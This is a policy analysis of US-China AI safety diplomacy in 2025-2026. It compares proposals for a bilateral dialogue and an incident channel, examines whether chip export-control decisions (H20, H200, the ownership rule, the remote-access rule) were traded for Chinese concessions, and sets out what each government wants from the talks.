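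Most advocates of narrow talks would leave limits on AI off the agenda. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject McGuire's view that the dialogue should aim for constraints on both countries' AI. They think even Paul Triolo's milder idea, red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft, goes too far for now. At a Brookings event on 6 October, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework. He replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

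Some measures to prevent terrorists from misusing AI would be easier to agree on than others. Chan proposes nonbinding guidelines for both countries to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. Both governments can easily support a rule that models must refuse to help build a pathogen, because companies lose almost nothing by following it. Open-weight models are harder to address because users can remove the refusals, so preventing misuse might mean not publishing the strongest models at all.

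MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make open models more secure, but they would not press China to restrict them. They argue that Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. They are probably right, but the talks would then sidestep one of the main ways a terrorist could get a dangerous model.

### Who would meet, and what they would discuss

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, presents the most detailed design among the Chinese proposals in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The table compares it with the others.

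| Proposal | Participants | Topics | What to keep back or leave out | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Officials, working closely with AI companies | Testing for extreme risks | How testers get models to disclose sensitive data; specialist knowledge in fields such as biology | Not specified |
| Sheehan | Officials; unofficial experts for less sensitive matters | Tests for new dangers; experience of regulation | Techniques that add too much capability | Ongoing dialogue |
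| MacCarthy and Schonander | Senior officials together with government technical experts | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; unreliable AI in critical infrastructure | Export controls; access to restricted US models; pressure over open models | Regular meetings, with contact in between if something urgent happens |
| Hass and Chan | Government agencies | Nonbinding guidelines; reports of misuse; a hotline | All but limited information about misuse | Not specified |
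| Xiao | A joint technical working group; emergency contacts in relevant agencies | Misuse by non-state actors; malfunctions; wider effects, such as those on children and jobs | Not specified | Regular meetings |
| Cai | Not specified | Risk categories; incident reports; testing methods; deepfakes | Model weights, training data and core engineering parameters | Not specified |

The authors disagree most about what role companies should have in the talks. Singer wants companies closely involved because they know their models best, though he would watch for their commercial interests. MacCarthy and Schonander would rely on experts inside government. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the risks but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. Without companies in the talks, governments could therefore agree on tests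 that no laboratory would find useful.

Singer's list of secrets would keep the talks from revealing how to misuse a model, while Cai's would protect Chinese companies from intrusive inspection. Negotiators could respect both lists, since a laboratory can explain how it tests a model without handing over the model. But if outsiders cannot examine anything on Cai's list, they will struggle to confirm that a laboratory ran its tests properly.

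Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate twelve subjects for talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Seven were former US officials with experience of government dialogues with China, and six took part in unofficial talks on AI safety. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to close security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The sample is tiny, and Kimmel drew it from professional contacts and referrals. Still, the more pessimistic group was the one that had negotiated with Beijing, and its members mostly agreed that the subjects were valuable but doubted that a common interest would be enough to make talks productive.

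At the October event, Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leaving detailed disclosure rules for later. This would suit the incident channel, for which the two governments have not yet published reporting rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not said who would staff it either.

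### Keeping the talks out of the trade negotiations

Keeping AI risk talks separate from trade may be impossible when finance officials run them at trade summits. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed both subjects in New York, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the meeting as preparation for possible agreements on trade, AI and other issues. In his 10 November speech, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside Chinese farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

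Advocates of narrow talks reply that officials already discuss export controls in separate economic channels. Kimmel would leave them there. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep them out of the AI talks, and they point out that McGuire agrees, although he wants much tighter controls. This answer would be stronger if different people ran the two channels, but He Lifeng and Bessent run both, so their discussions of chips could affect their discussions of AI incidents.

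Senior officials can, however, give the talks political backing that technical experts cannot. Chan told the October event that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", even if the dialogue looked limited at first. The practical compromise is for Bessent and He to authorise the talks and then leave them to a technical group that meets whether or not a summit is near. Xiao's working group would fit this arrangement, but neither government has announced one.

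Xiao also attaches a condition that weakens the separation from trade. She argues that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This modest restraint would probably make the meetings calmer, but it would give Beijing a reason to schedule talks whenever Washington was preparing new controls, and each meeting would delay them. In November Washington did what she advises against, issuing its rule on data centres abroad just before the Shenzhen summit.

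Some supporters of cooperation see no need to keep AI risk talks apart from trade. MacCarthy and Schonander count the journalist Sebastian Mallaby among those calling for work with China on AI risk. According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, and calls the controls "an act of aggression". He wants a pact, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange of information, which helps explain why only he is willing to offer concessions on export controls.

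### Talks while development goes on

Narrow talks might also reassure the public while laboratories carried on as before. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want to "talk but do nothing". A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules.

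MacCarthy and Schonander's own model, the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, illustrates the problem. In their account, each government thought human control wise for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, the pledge may have reassured both governments, but it did not change what either of them did. Even so, Xi agreed to it only after "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

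Sheehan replies that the most important decisions will be made inside each country, and that talks can improve them. American officials cannot take their Chinese counterparts' word that they are testing for a danger, but they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about it. Without such contact, leaders will assume their rival is ignoring safety and will feel pressure to do the same. Talks could bring a real benefit here, but that depends on what each side learns. If American officials learned that Chinese laboratories hardly tested their models, the talks would make the race worse.

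Others defend narrow talks as a first step. MacCarthy and Schonander think that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might become possible once regular contact has restored some trust, and Qi wants cooperation to grow through small, well-defined projects. But a commentary published by China-US Focus concedes that shared concerns about AI have so far "rarely translated into practical cooperation".

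The reasoning also has a gap, because a government that keeps a promise it wanted to keep anyway has given little evidence that it would keep one it would rather break. The talks could still save time later, because officials who had already defined a serious loss of control would be quicker to write a rule about it. The lack of such definitions held up the incident channel in September.

At the October event, Sheehan and Chan hoped the November meeting would produce a regular dialogue and some way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible. Neither government has yet reported either one.

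Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. They would have to negotiate the limits that the narrow talks had avoided, and Washington might have to offer something in return.

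## Whether chips have been exchanged for concessions so far

Since April 2025 Washington has repeatedly tightened and loosened its controls on chips and related technology, often within weeks of a meeting with Chinese negotiators. Critics see this as Trump trading chips for rare earths and soybeans. Timing alone is weak evidence of a trade, because the two countries' presidents and trade officials have met so often that almost any chip decision would fall close to a meeting. The evidence is stronger when an official says one step was taken in exchange for another, or when both governments set their measures to expire on the same day.

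### Design software and the H20

Three companies (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) sell most of the software that engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told them they needed a licence to supply China. The two countries had agreed a first tariff truce in Geneva earlier that month, but Washington thought Beijing was approving rare-earth exports too slowly.

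Negotiators agreed on a framework in London in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told Bloomberg that the United States would remove its countermeasures once China delivered rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry described the same exchange, saying Beijing would approve eligible export applications and Washington would cancel a series of restrictions. Washington lifted the software controls in early July.

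This is one of the clearest exchanges on record because both governments called it one. But neither side gained much that it had not had a few months earlier. Washington withdrew a restriction that was about six weeks old, and Beijing relaxed one it had introduced in April.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within limits set by the Biden administration. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick told CNBC that the administration had included the chip in its deal with China over rare-earth magnets, and Bessent called it a negotiating chip from the Geneva and London talks. China's Commerce Ministry, however, presented the sales as the US government's own initiative.

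American officials had some reason to exaggerate the link between H20 sales and the magnets, because a trade for magnets is easier to defend at home than a decision made because Nvidia persuaded them. Even so, two cabinet members volunteered that they had bargained with a security control, which governments usually deny doing. The H20 was probably part of the trade deal, although Beijing may have thought the magnets had already been exchanged for other concessions.

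In August Trump added a second condition, a share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and settled for 15. Beijing had no part in this arrangement. It was also legally awkward, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for considering licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia reported that the US government had not yet published a regulation to implement the payment.

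### The ownership rule

The ownership rule covers a company if its blacklisted owners' stakes add up to at least half, according to the official notice of the rule's suspension from the Commerce Department's export-control agency (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). If two blacklisted firms each held 25 per cent of a chip designer, the designer would face the same restrictions as they did.

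Lawyers who advise exporters read the Affiliates Rule suspension as part of a bargain. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes it as an exchange for China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls. International Trade Insights (2025) notes that the administration committed to it in the deal with China.

The renewal a year later is even better evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date of the US suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The notice's background section mentions neither China nor rare earths, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce. On 9 November Beijing extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, as AsiaOne's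 *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. It also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months and attributed that decision to the trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Governments acting independently would be unlikely to choose such similar periods.

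This was an exchange of one export control for another, and it did not allow Nvidia to sell China a better AI chip.

### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The permission did not cover the more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips (Fortune, 2025).

Press accounts disagree about whether this was a deal with Beijing. NDTV's *Trump Says US Will Allow Sale Of Nvidia H200 AI Chips* described it as an agreement with Xi, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, later referred to a licensing arrangement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". Trump's own post, which DW quotes, suggests something short of a deal. He wrote that he had informed Xi of the decision and that "President Xi responded positively!", but did not mention anything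 Xi had given in return. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the decision followed weeks of deliberation among Trump and his advisers, and that the price was a 25 per cent surcharge.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences and would now consider each application on its merits, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out what an applicant must demonstrate:

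- the exports will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers
- the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security

None of these conditions restricts what kind of AI model the buyer may train or requires anyone to test the model. The Next Web reported that the licences Washington granted in May also required buyers to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes, but that promise comes from the companies, not from Beijing.

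Trump imposed the surcharge as a tariff on 14 January, using a law on imports that threaten national security to place a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and Covington inferred in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that a chip made abroad would have to enter the United States and incur the duty before it could go on to China under the easier licensing policy. The duty on a chip with an import value of $30,000, for example, would be $7,500. By taxing the import, the government would avoid charging for the export licence.

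Washington therefore received money from the companies involved, but there is no published Chinese concession in return for the licences. Trump may have hoped that the decision would please Xi and help the truce. If so, the link between the licences and Chinese goodwill would be much looser than the one between design software and rare earths.

### The Beijing summit and the AI dialogue

If the US has exchanged chips for safety concessions, it most likely did so around the May 2026 summit. Shortly before the presidents met, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. Within days, the two governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue.

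It is unclear whether the presidents discussed chips. MLex reported that chip export controls were "notably absent" from the summit, whereas The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed the H200. The accounts could both be right if the two men discussed sales that Washington had already approved but did not negotiate over the controls themselves. The summit produced no new relief from the controls and no progress on rare earths, with China's exports of them still about 50 per cent below their level before the restrictions.

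Nobody in either government is on record saying that the licences were granted in exchange for the dialogue. That would have been an odd trade, because Beijing was not letting Chinese companies import the chips. American policy was also inconsistent. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action that same month against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department did not carry it out.

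In September, the truce extension was announced two days before the White House published its text on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The extension also prolonged Washington's suspension of the ownership rule, which is an export-control concession. But Beijing matched that concession with its own suspension of rare-earth controls, so it can be explained without assuming that Washington also gave it in exchange for the incident channel.

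### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November Washington filed a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of rented chips in data centres abroad. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

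The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a large training cluster. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator could not avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across connected sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

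The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting AI model weights, though the Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that policy.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual. Bessent's department was therefore restricting Chinese access to chips in the same week he was preparing for trade and AI talks in Shenzhen.

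According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick had warned Trump that controls of this kind would start a trade war with China. So far the controls have not done so. Ng reported that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader before. On 24 November Beijing extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of a near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quoted a Chinese trade researcher who called this "continued goodwill and flexibility", and noted that China still bans such exports to American military users.

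Three days after Washington filed the new rule, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. If Beijing had considered chip relief a condition of the AI talks, it could have used the rule to justify pausing them. The rule might explain why the SI Dialogue apparently missed its November session, though Beijing has not said so and the talks already lacked prepared detail. Beijing could still retaliate when its suspensions expire in January.

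### Why China bought so few H200s

Roy reports that by January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was saying that China was rejecting the H200. Six months later, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more Chinese companies had permission to buy the chip but that deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

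Bessent attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne. This misrepresents demand from Chinese companies, which badly want the chips. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

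Chinese companies ordered few H200s because Beijing limited their purchases. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors where possible for inference (running finished models). This gives Chinese laboratories some foreign chips where domestic ones are weakest and reserves a large market for Huawei and its domestic rivals. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last, since Washington had restricted the H20 and released it again within about three months in 2025. Beijing had treated the H20 similarly. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over the chip's security soon after Washington allowed sales again, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

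Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Some of the stock may have been sold in other quarters or recorded as sales to other places, or the estimate may be too high. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which fits the revenue figure better.

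The stockpile also shows that Beijing now decides whether these chips go any further. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there already count as exported to China.

This makes the H200 a poor bargaining piece. Its value in a negotiation depends on what the Chinese government would give up for it, which may be much less than Alibaba would pay. In the earlier worked example, China gained 6 units from chip relief and lost 3 by making a safety commitment, so it came out 3 ahead. If more H200 licences were worth only 1 unit to Beijing, it would end up 2 behind and refuse. Licences for chips that Beijing already declines to import may be worth nothing to it.

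Washington could offer something more attractive, such as Blackwell chips or relief from the new limits on renting. These would carry greater risks for the United States, and Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" in keeping the H200 as the strongest chip China can buy. But the November rule could make imports more valuable to Beijing, because a Chinese laboratory that loses access to a Malaysian data centre needs other chips, and Huawei cannot make enough. Washington would then have a better offer to make in 2027 than it had in 2026.

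For now, the presidents have little to trade in Miami. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Revenue, lobbying and domestic politics

Diplomacy is only one explanation for these decisions, and Nvidia's lobbying better explains the H200 approvals. Nvidia wanted the sales more than Beijing did. Reuters reported that the January easing followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang's argument about keeping China dependent had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick. Unlike a trade with Beijing, this explains why Washington kept approving chips that China was turning away. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*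 reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The revenue probably mattered more as a selling point than for its size. If the 25 per cent duty applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales, it would have raised $600 million in the quarter, while the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. But Trump could present the payment as a benefit to taxpayers, which made an unpopular decision easier to defend.

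Domestic politics best explains the November tightening. The Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted for months to restrict Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over diverted chips, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Caputo and Curi's sources say that Trump approved a crackdown on suspected diversion in May and August, but that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

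In November, Republicans lost the midterm elections, and Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The affair made the existing controls look weak and deprived Nvidia of its most effective lobbyist. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how Congress also supported tighter controls, and Tang noted that the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

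So Washington probably did not tighten the controls to gain leverage over Beijing or test its commitment to the AI talks. China's response is still informative, because Beijing faced the same restrictions whatever Washington's motive.

The elections may also affect what Trump would accept for chips, because Republicans did badly in farming states. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that an agricultural deal could help Trump at home and would be easier to reach than one on AI or chips. If Trump offers chips in the next few months, he is more likely to want China to buy soybeans than to agree to safety tests.

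### Which exchanges were real

| Decision | What Washington did | What Beijing gave | Evidence that the two were linked | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software, May–July 2025 | Required licences, then lifted the requirement | Approval of rare-earth exports | Strong: both governments described an exchange | None |
| H20, April–August 2025 | Restricted sales, then promised licences; sought 15% of revenue | Rare-earth magnets, according to US officials | Fairly strong: two cabinet members said so, but Beijing did not | None |
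| Ownership rule, September 2025 onwards | Introduced it, then suspended it until 10 January 2027 | Suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls | Strong: one package, renewed in parallel | None |
| H200, December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed licences, with a 25% tariff | Nothing published | Weak: Trump informed Xi, and some reports call it an agreement | None |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Cleared about ten H200 buyers beforehand; no new relief at the summit | Agreement to an AI dialogue | Very weak: timing only | None; a dialogue is not a commitment |
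| Remote access, November 2026 | Tightened controls | Nothing in return; kept its suspensions on critical metals | No sign of an exchange | None linked to chips; Bessent reports a separate military understanding |

The H20 is the only case in which Washington probably eased limits on an AI chip in exchange for an economic concession. It made similar bargains over two other controls, those on design software and the ownership rule. Critics are therefore right that Trump's government has treated security restrictions as something to trade. Their argument is weaker for the H200, where the decision looks more like a concession to Nvidia, with a payment to the Treasury, than a bargain with Xi.

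None of the six decisions exchanged chips for safety concessions. The AI dialogue followed a batch of chip licences that China barely used, and no chip relief accompanied the incident channel in September. Xi's remarks on human control, and the military understanding that Bessent reported, came just after Washington had tightened its export controls. The AI talks of 2026 have therefore advanced without chip concessions that Beijing is known to have valued. But Beijing has had to promise very little in those talks, and it might still demand chips in return for a commitment that restrained its own laboratories.

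## What Washington and Beijing each want from AI talks

Washington and Beijing both want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and to avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack. On most other AI subjects, they want different things or neither wants to be bound. Their first official AI talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, went badly for a similar reason.

### Geneva, May 2024

According to Singer's Carnegie account, the US sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts to get export controls lifted. Other accounts support much of this, but the contrast is slightly oversimplified.

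The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator alongside the diplomats. According to Geopolitechs, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side and the technical agencies supported it. In its view, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. The American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls, so Washington kept chips out of the talks by choice.

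Both governments aired grievances, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. But objecting to export controls is different from offering safety commitments in exchange for lifting them. Singer writes that such a deal was rejected in 2024, but does not say who proposed it or what China would have promised.

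The claim that Beijing did not take extreme risks seriously rests more narrowly on the accounts of four attendees. They told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

Two former American officials explain this behaviour differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks loss of control seemed abstract to Beijing because Chinese companies were focused on practical uses of AI, while American companies were racing to match human ability in every field. He also thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap whenever Washington proposes to limit a capability. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was ever that ignorant or uninterested.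 He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and the heads of China's top laboratories have complained about a shortage of computing power.

If Sullivan is right, a frightening enough model should have made Beijing more willing to discuss the danger itself. If Beijing was only feigning indifference, it should have used the alarm to ask for chips. The evidence since Mythos favours Sullivan, who says that Beijing's urgency has risen. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials kept chip export controls out of the AI talks when they met in New York in September 2026. This was a real change from Geneva, but it may have been easy to make, because the same officials were negotiating over trade that day and could have raised chips there.

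### Trump and Bessent

Trump's statements on AI risk seem contradictory. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Ten days later he hosted the summit that endorsed the incident channel. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI but said its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted his position with Xi's call for cooperation. Bloomberg quoted Trump as opposing "any form of robust regulation", a broader objection that would leave very little he could sign. If he objects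 only to global rules, he could still sign a deal with Xi.

These positions are more consistent than they look, because Trump accepts precautions that place almost no burden on American companies, such as a phone line, and resists any that might slow them down. His worry about hackers is also compatible with calling extinction fears a hoax.

Bessent made a more developed argument during the Beijing summit, saying that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China led (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But America also led in 2024, and the Geneva talks still failed. The lead may help persuade Beijing to talk, but it isn't enough to make the talks succeed.

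Bessent's argument also limits what he can agree to. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Someone who believes this will accept a safety measure only if it preserves that lead, and Beijing has little reason to accept a measure designed to keep it behind.

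Within those limits, Bessent wants to discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also has a commercial and political aim. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he spoke of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems" before the New York meeting. In May he had said more bluntly that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world".

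### Who runs the talks for Washington

A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China", which is a reason to have them lead negotiations with Beijing but not assessments of AI models. The Treasury also has its own stake in AI risk. After Mythos exposed flaws in banks' software, the department worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix them. Bessent would have to deal with a cyberattack that brought down the payments system, whether it came from a government, a gang or a runaway AI agent. The Treasury would therefore want early warnings and tighter control of models that are good at hacking.

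Much of the rest of the agenda belongs to other departments. Commerce decides on chip licences, and Bessent told CNBC in May that he had not known about the H200 approvals. Commerce also includes CAISI, which tests advanced models, so exchanging testing methods would need Lutnick's cooperation. Lutnick resisted tighter chip controls and led the AI discussions at the G20 meeting in North Carolina, which produced principles against AI-specific rules. He would probably want talks that left American companies free to sell and imposed no new regulation on them. Rules on military AI would fall to the Defense Department, although Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding.

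On 4 October Trump added another task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Intelligence agencies usually want to learn what a rival can do and protect their own side's secrets, so Clayton's officials might welcome detailed Chinese incident reports but object to equally detailed American ones. This is a guess based on how such agencies normally behave. Bessent has remained the public voice of the China talks.

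Few in Washington supported an ambitious deal before the Beijing summit. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said in May that there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Semafor found that the debate over the talks did not divide neatly along party lines, and that even people who saw value in a channel for talks were wary of trusting China.

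### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials and scholars express concern about losing control of AI and about criminals misusing it. They also want equal standing with the United States and an end to American technology restrictions. The evidence is clearest for equal standing, which Chinese officials raise at almost every opportunity.

In Shenzhen, Xi said the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to the Chinese readout. Guo Jiakun had used the same words about the AI dialogue on 28 September, Global Times reported in *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Bessent, by contrast, asked for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan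 University says China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone had defined. Her remarks appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a survey of Chinese opinion around the May summit by the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Beijing's reluctance to be seen running the world with Washington extends to AI. In June the spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July Xi called for a "just and equitable" global system in a speech at a Shanghai conference, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) records. When a reporter asked in September whether a two-country dialogue marked a change in this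 policy, Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington. An incident channel is consistent with both positions, but a joint ceiling on frontier models would be harder to defend to the rest of the world.

Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control is the best official evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of it. The AI dialogue and incident channel he had agreed to in Washington two months earlier are not specifically about loss of control. Chinese experts have been more explicit, some of them before Mythos. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official AI dialogue to resume. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. In May, an essay from the China Institutes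 of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, citing Mythos. AI Safety in China cautions that such views are not government policy, though they help shape the debate.

Chinese officials express less concern about AI risk when the proposed remedy is slower development. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Guo warned that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Beijing seems to accept that people could lose control of AI, but it has not offered to give up anything to prevent that.

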